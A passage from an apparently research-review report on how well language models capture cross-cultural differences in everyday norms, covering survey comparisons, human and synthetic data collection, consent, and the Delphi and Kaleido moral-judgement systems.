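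The models identified the pattern much better for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models generally did better on behaviours that people call vulgar. This link first appeared with GPT-5 and held in all three later models.

One possible reason is reporting bias, since travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public but seldom say where people read newspapers. Another is that a model may not need specific information about kissing, because norms about vulgar behaviour follow how religious and traditional a society is, and the model could easily learn that from general descriptions of the country. These explanations are hard to tell apart with only 15 behaviours.

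The models' estimates were also more accurate for more developed societies. The correlation between error and the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. Most of this link disappeared after two adjustments, so it may not be mainly the effect of having more text about rich countries.

The first adjustment was for how unusual a society's norms are, since developed societies tend to be closer to the world average. The second was for how widely a society's ratings range between scenarios. Developed societies tend to have a wide range, which the models presumably fit better because they exaggerate the differences between scenarios. Development and a wide range go together so often that the data can't fully separate their effects.

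Prompting in local languages helped a little. The main prompts were in English, so the researchers repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. Correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the estimated differences between societies grew in all four models.

Larger differences between countries were not always more accurate. With local-language prompts, Claude Opus 4.6's spread doubled from 41% to 82% of the survey's, but its correlation with the survey rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. A model may use the rating scale differently in different languages. The researchers also prompted each model about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. GPT-5.4 separated the countries much more when the prompts about each country were in that country's language. When the prompts about all four were in the same language, it separated them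 no more on average than it had in English.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a cleaner test, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The researchers measured how much of the surveyed difference each model recovered, where 1 would mean all of it and 0 none. Scores ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic, so the models recovered essentially none of the difference between the two countries' norms. This test was harder than the others in one respect, because the Saudi survey had no questions about kissing, the behaviour on which the models do best.

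### Tests on broad values and contested issues

Researchers compared models with surveys of general values before anyone tested them on everyday norms across this many societies. In 2024, Tao and colleagues tested five GPT models against nationally representative surveys. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their finding that the models' values closely resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. On a widely used map of the world's cultures, all five fell in the quarter where people are secular and value self-expression. These models are now old, but models' preference for something like American norms when no society is named shows that the tendency has not disappeared.

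Models can look better on tests of contested moral issues than on tests of everyday norms. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared models with two international surveys. The World Values Survey asked people in 55 countries whether 19 kinds of conduct, such as divorce and cheating on taxes, are ever justifiable. A Pew survey asked about eight issues in 39 countries. The correlations for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were 0.50 and 0.62, respectively. Several earlier open models had correlations that were near zero or negative.

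GPT-4o is older than all four models in the everyday-norms comparison, so it would be surprising if it predicted cultural differences much better. More likely, the two studies calculate different correlations. Mohammadi and colleagues seem to have pooled all country-issue pairs. A model's score then improves if it correctly predicts that people disapprove of theft more than of divorce, even if it can't predict how countries differ.

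Suppose, with invented numbers, that theft has an average rating of −0.9 in one country and −0.7 in another, and divorce has ratings of 0.2 and 0.4. A model that answers −0.8 for theft and 0.3 for divorce in both countries misses the differences between the countries, but its pooled correlation with the survey is still 0.98. The everyday-norms comparison avoids this problem by calculating a separate correlation across societies for each scenario.

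The topics differ too. People argue in public about abortion and homosexuality, and religion largely predicts national opinion on them. The data from Mohammadi and colleagues may also be flawed, because they set missing answers to 0 on a scale that starts at 1 before averaging each country's answers. If those zeros entered the averages, countries where many people declined to answer would look stricter than they are.

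Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, tested how well models predict the full range of people's answers. They gave nine older open models descriptions such as a country, age group and gender, covering 2,420 groups in 59 countries, and had the models answer 160 questions from the World Values Survey. Predictions were more accurate for wealthier and more technologically advanced countries, but the differences were modest, with a standard deviation between countries of about 3% to 5% of the average score. The study did not adjust for how typical each country's answers are, so it doesn't show that wealth itself is the cause.

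### Knowing whose norm it is

A model can also fail by applying a norm to the wrong people. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,348 norms specific to one of 49 countries and 975 that it classes as universal, such as the ban on torture. At least two of three annotators had to confirm each classification, and the annotators for the specific norms knew the culture at first hand. The paper tests 21 models.

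When asked to classify a norm on its own, no model called more than 8% of the specific norms universal. Some models often made the opposite error, and GPT-4.1 labelled 70% of the universal norms as specific. The pattern reversed when the question named one country at a time and asked whether the norm was specifically part of that country's culture. Models then almost never linked a universal norm to a country, but some linked as many as a third of the specific norms to a country other than the one on record.

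Liang and colleagues conclude that the most common error depends on the question's format. The wording probably explains part of the reversal. Hardly any model would answer that a ban on torture is specific to Brazil, so the second format makes questions about universal norms easy.

In the second format, all 21 models also linked norms to a wrong country in the same region more often than to one in a distant region. This fits with the failure to separate Algeria from Saudi Arabia, since the models seem to have learned what is customary in a region but not how its countries differ. But some of these errors may be correct answers. The benchmark lists the rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice as Chinese, and a model that also links it to Japan loses credit, although many Japanese people follow it too.

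In a final test, each model judged whether a false statement about a norm was accurate. Some statements attributed a country's norm to one of its neighbours. Models accepted these statements or gave other wrong guidance 41% to 71% of the time, as graded by GPT-5.5. So a model may not correct a traveller who has confused two countries' customs.

### Why models get the differences wrong

The models may have been trained on too little text about how societies differ, or the prompts may fail to bring out what they learned. The models may also convert their knowledge into numbers badly, which is a problem of *calibration*. The training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant may also remove differences the model had learned. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* does not settle which explanation is right, but other evidence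 makes some more plausible than others.

Poor calibration can't be the main problem, because it would mostly affect the size of the predicted differences between societies. A model that predicted the right pattern but used too narrow a range of numbers would still have a correlation near 1, like the first model in the three-society example. The actual correlations are about a quarter to a third.

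Some compression is even sensible for a model that knows little. If a set of estimates has a positive correlation *r* with the true values, the average squared error is smallest when

spread of the estimates = *r* × spread of the true values.

GPT-5's estimates have a correlation of 0.27 with the survey, so they would be most accurate if they differed between societies about 27% as much as the survey results do. They differ 49% as much. This comparison is rough because the correlation and the 49% are both averages over scenarios. It suggests that increasing the differences in GPT-5's estimates to match the survey would make them less accurate, unless the model also learned which societies differ.

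Better prompts have brought only small gains. The researchers tried asking directly how appropriate a behaviour is and using a scale from 0 to 100, but compression remained with both changes. Telling GPT-5 that the respondents were students raised the correlation with students' ratings by only 0.02. Prompting may matter more for value surveys. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that direct survey questions often draw neutral or cautious answers, and replaces them with choices between two actions.

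Models may also contain some information that their answers don't show. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined the internal activity of models as they processed the names of 43 countries. Countries that the models represented in similar ways tended to have similar answers in the World Values Survey, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.52. Geographic distance had a correlation of 0.25 with the survey, only slightly below the low end of that range.

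Several studies suggest that gaps in the training data are part of the problem. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) traced what OLMo-7B wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures back to the model's public training data. The model produced more memorised items for cultures that appeared often in that data, and none for some rare cultures. It also mentioned very common items whatever the culture. Jian and colleagues found that accuracy usually improved when the prompt included the same group's answers to related questions, which suggests that the models had lacked the information.

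Missing text is only part of the explanation. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) studied how models handle names and other terms associated with Arab and Western cultures. In Arabic, models performed poorly even on some terms that were very frequent in their training text, because the same words had other meanings. Adding more Arabic text would not necessarily fix this. Neither this study nor the one on food and clothing examined norms, so the link between gaps in training text and errors about conduct remains an inference.

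Later training reduces the variety in models' predictions of how people answer surveys. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of people from 12 countries and had them predict those people's answers to the World Values Survey. Answers from the raw version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, were spread 1.22 times as widely as real people's. After a first stage of training on example instructions and replies, this ratio fell to 0.59, with almost no gain in accuracy. It fell further for non-Western countries (to 0.43) than for Western ones (to 0.81), although it had been similar for both groups in the raw model.

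These figures measure differences among people within a country. A model could erase those and still preserve the difference between, say, Kenya and Sweden. But both kinds of difference disappeared on the question of whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. One model predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents from 11 countries. That version had been further trained on survey answers, but GPT-4o's predictions did not vary either. Respondents' actual answers averaged 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria, on a scale where 1 means never justifiable.

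"Never" is a good answer to whether wife-beating is right, but it doesn't accurately describe what people in Kenya told the survey. Some of that knowledge may remain in the model. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o to state how a group's answers would be distributed and then drew answers from that distribution, the answers to this question varied again, but accuracy fell by 12 percentage points.

*Whose Norms?* (2026) found that instruction training made Llama give more weight to a person's own preferences, but made models from DeepSeek and Mistral give more weight to cultural norms. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that training on cultural data brings models closer to the target groups but makes their answers less varied.

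The weak correlations suggest that missing knowledge is the largest cause of errors about everyday norms, though prompting and later training probably contribute. Researchers could test the role of training fairly easily by running the 150 scenarios on an open model before and after instruction training. If the model already made societies look too similar before instruction training, that training could not be the main cause.

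Models newer than the four in the comparison may be better at predicting how everyday norms differ, but no published results yet seem to show whether the newest ones are. The researchers used two of these, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, to help prepare their paper but did not test either on the survey. Liang and colleagues tested nothing newer than Claude Opus 4.7, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), another study based on the World Values Survey, used GPT-5.4 and three other models of about the same age or older. A newer model won't necessarily do better, since GPT-5.4 was no better at this than GPT-5.

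## Can the gaps be filled by asking people or by generating data?

If models get everyday norms wrong mainly because they lack information, more data should help. Developers can pay people for their judgements, rewrite existing surveys as training examples, or have a model write new scenarios. Using a model is much faster and cheaper than paying people, but it can only write about what it has already learned or what someone gives it.

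### Asking people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes an early attempt to record what a varied group of people want from AI models and who those people are. In late 2023, 1,500 participants filled in a survey about their background and values. They then held about six conversations each with language models: two on any subject, two on their values, and two on something people in their community disagree about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings of answers from 21 models.

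Participants rated a model's answers, not a person's conduct, so these ratings may reflect tone or length as much as values. But participants chose what to write about, and relationships, religion and job searches were common topics, so PRISM contains some situations that no researcher thought of. It probably contains few uneventful situations, because the instructions steered two-thirds of the conversations towards values or controversy.

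PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries. MLCommons' *Introducing PRISM* gives 38 countries, presumably counting where people lived. Both numbers overstate the coverage. All the participants spoke English and joined through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and about 600 belonged to samples matched to the British and American censuses. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) counted only nine participants from India, nine from Japan, and one each from Brazil and Malaysia.

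Kirk and colleagues also tested how much it matters who gets asked. They drew small groups at random from the American sample, let each group pick its favourite model, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10 picked a poor model more often than groups of 100. Compared with representative groups of 100, groups of 100 white people tended to pick models that suited the American sample as a whole slightly better but suited non-white Americans worse. No choice could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when people compared its answers with those of other models.

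How raters' disagreements are handled also affects a model's behavior. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that preserving them reduced a model's toxic output about 53% more than majority voting did.

PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes each, or about £16,000 in total. This excludes platform fees and the researchers' time, but it is still a small sum by the standards of AI development.

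### When every answer is alike

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) identifies a problem that more participants would not solve. People can only choose among the answers they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would rather hear that healing takes time. To use invented numbers, say 40 of 100 participants want the religious reply, but all four answers offered are secular. Those 40 pick whichever answer is best worded. The dataset then records 100 choices of a secular answer and does not show that 40 people wanted a religious one.

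To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for help with talking to one's mother. For most requests, the answers varied along one of two dimensions that summarise much of the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing economic and physical security ("survival") to valuing individual autonomy ("self-expression"). Each participant saw 20 requests, each with an answer from each end of a dimension, a balanced answer, and the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

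People's choices were widely spread in all five countries. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, and nearly all of the English answers fell in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of the human scores fell in the region the models covered. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some shifted towards traditional answers.

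The two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries. Preferences varied far more within countries than between them, so a dataset with one set of "Indian" preferences and one set of "French" ones would miss most of the variation the survey found.

Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help, because a model can vary its wording without varying its values. Zhang and colleagues instead propose *negatively correlated sampling*, in which each answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by asking a single model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. When models wrote each answer separately, a set of four included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. With the new instruction, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

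Zhang and colleagues also tested whether varied answers make values easier to learn. They took the opening messages from PRISM and had GPT-4o pick the answer closest to a given value, such as traditional values, in place of a person who holds it. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on those choices and had GPT-4o compare the model's answers from before and after training. If training had no effect, the trained model would be expected to win 50% of comparisons. With a common training method, it won 50% to 62% when the options were ordinary answers, and it made little difference whether one model or 21 had written those answers. With deliberately varied options, it won 64% to 87%. Because GPT-4o supplied both the choices and the verdicts, the result shows that varied options carry a clearer signal, but not that the trained model would please people who hold traditional values.

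The method introduces its own distortion because the model determines which values the answers reflect. A religious participant may have to choose between a secular answer and a caricature of a religious one. Values that the model does not produce are still missing.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. One preferred an answer because it recognised that each child develops at their own pace. Explanations like this record some of the values behind a judgement that a label alone would omit.

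Recruiting annotators was harder than recruiting survey participants. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Annotators needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the staff who checked the explanations could not read the other languages. The dataset therefore contains a lot of Hindi, but none of it comes from people who speak only Hindi. In India, 69% of the annotators were men and 74% were under 35. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software, and many needed help by live video call. A second round of recruitment made it possible to select a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

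### Turning surveys into examples

Large social surveys have already done much of this recruiting, using trained interviewers who visit people in person. PLURAL builds on the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. Respondents mostly ticked boxes, and such answers are poor training material for a chatbot, so Agarwal and colleagues use language models to turn them into requests for advice.

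The survey has 59 groups of related questions. The team kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, and dropped those about matters such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services. The initial release covers 20 countries, with 100 respondents from each, chosen to match the country's mix of sex, age and education.

In the first of two generation stages, a model receives one respondent's background and their answers to one group of questions, and writes five *preference triplets*. Each triplet consists of a request for advice, a reply the respondent should prefer and a reply they should like less. In the second stage, a model expands each short reply into the kind of answer an assistant would give, without changing its position. Agarwal and colleagues put the total at about 500,000 triplets, although five triplets for each of 41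 groups and 2,000 respondents would make only 410,000.

In one triplet, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the preferred reply advises against it. The respondent had presumably told an interviewer that they would not join such strikes, and the model invented the accidents. Someone who disapproves of unofficial strikes in general might well join one after accidents like these. The triplet is reasonable evidence of the respondent's attitude to unofficial strikes, but nobody asked them about this situation.

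Agarwal and colleagues read 50 triplets and found that 98% were faithful to the survey answers. The mistakes they noticed included Western names in a Malaysian scenario and a cannabis shop in Japan, where cannabis is illegal. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time using the original survey answers and 78% using the triplets, compared with 20% for random guessing. The generated text therefore seems to keep most, but not all, of the differences between countries.

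To test whether a model could learn from the triplets, the team trained separate versions of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Each version then answered 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, an older study of middle managers in 62 societies, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions. Training reduced the average distance from each country's GLOBE scores by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). The error for India was still 0.94 points on the seven-point scale, down from 1.30.

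The survey answers seem to matter. When the team used the same two stages but replaced the Indian respondents with invented Indian characters, the error fell by 7.0%, compared with 18.1% for the same number of triplets from real respondents. The model's general representation of an Indian person evidently contains less information than 100 Indian people's answers to a questionnaire.

In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 evaluators chose which of two answers was more typical of values in their country. They chose PLURAL's model over the untrained one with an estimated probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the figures were 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil. These numbers probably exaggerate the difference an ordinary user would notice, because the team picked the 36 dilemmas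 on which the two models' scores differed most. Asking which answer is more typical also favors answers that match a national stereotype. Most of the Indian and Brazilian evaluators were men, and more than half were under 30.

PLURAL reproduces whatever respondents said, so if someone told the interviewer that bribery can be justified, or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains a persuasive argument for that view. Agarwal and colleagues leave it to others to decide what to do with such examples. This is defensible for a record of opinion but riskier for training data, because a developer who trains on the whole dataset has in effect decided to keep them.

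Researchers can also avoid generated text by collecting existing statements. For *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) chose 699 statements by hand from governments, news agencies and civil rights groups, in five languages that members of the team spoke at or near native level. Every statement has a known source. But the statements concern public issues such as immigration and surrogacy, and the five annotators were all White and lived in the United States, Britain or the European Union. Choosing statements by hand is also slow, and a small team would need many years to cover everyday life in even a few countries.

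### Scenarios written by models

Two projects from the second half of 2026 start from written norms and have models invent situations where those norms apply. *NORMCRAFT* begins with 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, or about five for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, writes scenarios of three kinds, in which someone has not yet acted, has followed the norm, or has broken it. Not every norm gets all three kinds, and the final training set has 1,290 examples.

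A medium-sized model then learns to identify the norm behind a scenario. It passes the norm to a second model, which writes the reply. In one example, a user asks for advice about sunscreen, and the norm leads the second model to add advice about suitable clothing. The table shows the percentage of replies that mention at least one relevant norm on two sets of questions, one from CultureBank (the collection drawn from TikTok and Reddit comments) and one from SafeWorld (a separate benchmark).

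| Help given to the model that replies | SafeWorld | CultureBank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 81.3 |
| Norms from an untrained model | 72.7 | 67.7 |
| Norms from an untrained model shown three examples | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| Norms from the trained model | 76.8 | 81.6 |

On SafeWorld, most of the gain came from having any model state the norms first, and the 1,290 generated examples added about four points. On CultureBank, the trained model scored no better on this measure than a model given no help, although its replies contained a larger share of relevant norms. Another language model scored the replies. When two people rated replies to 50 of the SafeWorld questions, the untrained model with three examples scored slightly higher than the trained one (75% against 73%). A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 84.3% on the full SafeWorld set with no special training. The generated scenarios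 seem mainly useful for making a small model behave more like a large one.

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 1,636 norms from three existing datasets and placed each in up to three settings that differed in time, place and the relationships between the people. Each scenario should give enough clues to work out the norm without stating it. To check this, one model tried to answer the question without seeing the norm, and a second compared the answer with the norm and looked for places where the scenario revealed it. Other models then rewrote the scenario or advised on a better answer. The researchers discarded scenarios that kept failing and ended up with 4,192 questions about 19 cultures.

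This filter could work against the purpose of the dataset by removing the norms that would be most useful to teach the model. A norm that is new to the answering model will probably fail every time, however good the scenario is. The process lost at most 15% of the possible questions here, since three settings per norm could have produced no more than 4,908. But a developer who applied the same filter to norms from less documented societies might lose many more.

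Yuan and colleagues had a range of models answer the questions and used GPT-5.6 to score the answers from 1 to 5. They used these scores to train a *reward model*, which rates answers so that another model can learn from the ratings. Training with it raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 3.27 to 3.69 on 222 held-out questions. Adding a second reward for basing the answer on the right norm raised it to 3.86. GPT-5.6 scored both the training and the test answers, so part of the gain may be that the model learned to write answers that GPT-5.6 scores highly. But GPT-5.6's scores agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other. On a benchmark from another team, Qwen3-4B improved from 56.2 to 60.3 out of 100 with both rewards, but the larger Qwen3-8B fell from 60.1 to 58.8.

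Both projects use only norms that someone had already written down. Both draw on NormAd, an earlier collection of etiquette from 75 countries, so their agreement about a custom would be weak evidence that the custom exists. Generated scenarios can show a model how a known norm applies at a bus stop or a wedding, but someone has to find and record the norm first.

For pictures, generation has the further drawback found in *NormViz*, where models recognised norms much more easily in generated images than in real photographs.

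### Copies of copies

Models can also stand in for the annotators. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment, using the profile the person had given in the original study. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones. But they predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own repeated judgements did, chose different topics, and were much more alike than the people they were imitating. Simulated users might therefore be enough for a developer who only wants to know which of four models is most popular, but not for someone who wants to know how people differ.

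This loss of variety builds up when one model learns from another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in two societies rate a behaviour 2 points apart on average. A generator that halves such differences writes examples in which the societies are 1 point apart. If a model trained on those examples halves the difference again, it puts the societies 0.5 points apart, a quarter of the real difference. In general, if each model in a chain of *k* models keeps a share *s* of the difference it learns from, the last one keeps

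*s*^*k*.

With *s* = 0.5, four models in a row would leave about 6% of the original difference.

Halving is realistic for the first step, since current models' estimates of everyday norms differ between societies by slightly less than half as much as people's ratings do. PLURAL measured the second step. The countries' GLOBE profiles were 0.494 points apart on average, but the five models trained to match them were 0.089 points apart, or 18% as much. Training on the preferred replies alone, without the contrasting ones, kept 23% of the difference, and a second pass over the data raised this to 30%. At least some of the loss therefore came from the training method, not the survey. If another developer used the models that kept 18% to write a new dataset, and models trained on it kept 18% of what remained, about 3% of the differences between countries would be left.

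Fresh human data prevents the differences from disappearing altogether. Suppose that a fraction *h* of each new model's training data comes from people and the rest from the previous model, and that each new model keeps a share *s* of the average difference in its data. If the previous model's differences were a fraction *d* of the real ones, the new model's are

*s*(*h* + (1 − *h*)*d*).

Over many rounds, this settles at

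*sh* / (1 − *s*(1 − *h*)).

With *s* = 0.5 and half of the data from people, the models keep a third of the real difference. This falls to 9% when a tenth of the data comes from people, and to zero when none does. Real training is messier, but the calculation suggests that a small amount of human data in a large synthetic dataset preserves little of the variety.

### Consent and payment

Participants in PRISM gave informed consent, and those who returned for PRISM-X consented again to having their new answers linked to the old ones. Most people whose conduct ends up in training data never had this choice. The blogger who wrote about her brother's giggles probably did not expect a language model to learn from the post, and her brother may not have agreed to being written about at all.

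Stories about conduct nearly always involve other people, so the writer's consent is not enough. Community Alignment told annotators not to include names, addresses or anything else that could identify them. That protects the annotator fairly well, but a detailed account of a quarrel with a mother-in-law could identify her to anyone who knows the family, even without names. Film makes this harder, because a person wearing a camera can consent only for themselves, and blurring everyone else's faces removes the expressions that made the footage useful.

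The survey respondents whose answers underlie PLURAL are a less obvious case. They agreed to answer an interviewer's questions, but probably few of them imagined a model writing arguments on their behalf about strikes and wars. The triplets do not name them, and the survey's data were already available to researchers, so the harm to any one respondent is probably small. Still, a respondent might reasonably object to a dataset that presents an invented opinion as theirs.

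Pay varied widely between these projects. PRISM-X paid £12 an hour, more than the original PRISM, and PLURAL paid its evaluators $8. Community Alignment paid much more, but its rates rose with education. A university degree does not make someone better at reporting what their neighbours expect at a funeral. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues call participation in their own project "thin" because the people who supply feedback do not usually share the profits from it.

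### When people refuse

Consent is only meaningful if people can refuse, and refusals change what a dataset covers. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 households to film their evenings, and 100 of these households quarrel often. Half of the quarrelsome households refuse, but only a tenth of the others do. The researchers end up with 50 quarrelsome households out of 860, or about 6% instead of 10%. Recruiting more households in the same way would not correct this. The footage would make home life look calmer than it is, whereas posts on Reddit make it look more quarrelsome.

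A whole community may also refuse. Under the CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), a people should have a say over data about them even when individual members have consented. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, applies a similar idea. It has built speech recognition from recordings of Māori speakers and controls who can use the recordings.

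The main argument against letting communities refuse is that models will answer questions about them anyway. If the only accounts of a people's funerals come from missionaries and tourists, a model will repeat what missionaries and tourists wrote, so a refusal could leave the community worse represented. That harm would fall mostly on the community itself, which is a good reason to let it decide whether to take the risk. Its members may know that some of their ceremonies are not meant for outsiders, or that earlier researchers took recordings and gave nothing back. Developers are badly placed to make that decision for them, because they gain from better coverage whatever happens to the recordings.

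Deciding who speaks for a community is harder. Elders might refuse to share stories that younger members want a chatbot to be trained on, and a government might claim to speak for a minority it mistreats. An individual's right to withhold their own story seems easier to defend than a leader's right to withhold the whole community's stories.

When people do refuse, a dataset can record that they were asked and declined. Later users would then be less likely to mistake the gap for a lack of customs, or to fill it with customs invented by a model.

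## How well do systems trained on collected judgements handle new situations?

A dataset will lack most of the situations that people ask about, however carefully its builders fill the gaps. For example, probably no collection covers whether to wear trainers to a colleague's funeral, so a system has to work out the answer from other cases. Researchers usually test this ability by training a system on part of a dataset and checking its answers on the rest. This is a fairly easy test, because the same people wrote and judged both parts.

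### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

Delphi is the best-known system of this kind. A team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released it in 2021 and published their own assessment of it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). They trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, 144,000 from Moral Stories, 28,000 from Social Bias Frames (a set of social media posts annotated for the stereotypes they imply) and 21,000 from ETHICS.

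People made far fewer than 1.7 million judgements. Nearly nine-tenths of the bank comes from Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules, which 137 crowd workers wrote. Software turned each rule into several training items. For example, it used "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to produce the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". It also rephrased acts as questions, added background and varied the grammar and punctuation. This helps a system cope with different phrasings but adds no new opinions.

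Delphi started as an 11-billion-parameter Google language model with extra training on common-sense questions. It classifies a described act as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and adds a short phrase such as "It's rude". On 1,000 unseen items from the Norm Bank, crowd workers accepted 92.8% of its answers. GPT-3 scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with some, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% with none. Since examples helped GPT-3 so much, they would probably have brought GPT-4 closer to Delphi too.

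Delphi reached 86.9% on an automatic version of the test after training on just 0.1% of the labelled items, fewer than 2,000. Training on the full set raised this only to 93.2%. Most of its ability to predict approval and disapproval probably came from its earlier training on ordinary text.

For a harder test, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple acts. In an example from *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Delphi called it wrong to ignore the boss's phone call during working hours but okay during a meeting. Whenever added context made people's judgement more or less favourable, Delphi's judgement changed in the same direction. In 74.5% of cases, the size of the change matched too. These results are better evidence of generalisation than the 92.8% figure, though the set is small and the people who built the system wrote it.

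### Where Delphi failed

The public sent more than four million queries to Delphi's demonstration website, and many visitors tried to make it give bad answers. Small changes of wording could change its verdict. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* gives an example in which "becoming a robot" was bad but "becoming a cyborg" was acceptable. Delphi also handled differences of scale poorly. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it judged spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children acceptable, and judged it wrong only at $15 billion. Visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the website had a disclaimer.

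Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the team's admission that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry. Being in a hurry excuses many small lapses, so a system trained on everyday examples may apply the excuse too widely. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that the moral content of a remark often lies in what it implies in context, and that this severely limits how far current training methods generalise.

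To measure bias against groups, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted any failure to affirm a right as an error. Delphi made errors on 1.3% of the statements, but on 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or social position, such as poor or homeless people. It made no errors on those about gender or sexual orientation.

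Some of these errors may accurately describe the world, since poor people in many places can't exercise their legal rights. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2%. The lower rate is the better measure of prejudice, because the reworded statement is unlikely to be read as a description of current conditions.

The team then tried two fixes. For Delphi+, annotators corrected Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the website, many of them about race, gender or other identities. Also training on these corrections cut the error rates to 0.7% and 0.1%. The other fix, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules. Given "shooting a bear to save your child", it collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole act, on its parts and on paraphrases, along with verdicts from ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then discards as few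 verdicts as it can to remove contradictions, and takes a majority vote among the rest. The method raised accuracy on difficult queries from the website by 3.7 points and lowered it on the Norm Bank by 2.0.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that nobody has shown the Norm Bank to be a good sample of situations that call for moral judgement, or said how one could tell. It also criticises Delphi for mixing morality with other kinds of advice. Delphi's outputs included medical advice (it is bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy) and religious advice (Mormons should not drink coffee). Jiang and colleagues reply that they included social conventions deliberately, because some moral psychologists see no coherent line between conventions and morals. This is a reasonable defence of including table manners, but it doesn't really apply to advice about allergies.

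Delphi's developers conclude that it mainly reflects the views of part of the American population and is not ready to serve as an authority on how people should act.

### Kaleido and the values behind a verdict

A single verdict such as "It's okay" doesn't show whether the values behind it conflict. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kaleido, a model that lists the values, rights and duties that bear on an act. Kaleido estimates how relevant each one is and whether it supports the act, opposes it or could do either. If someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it.

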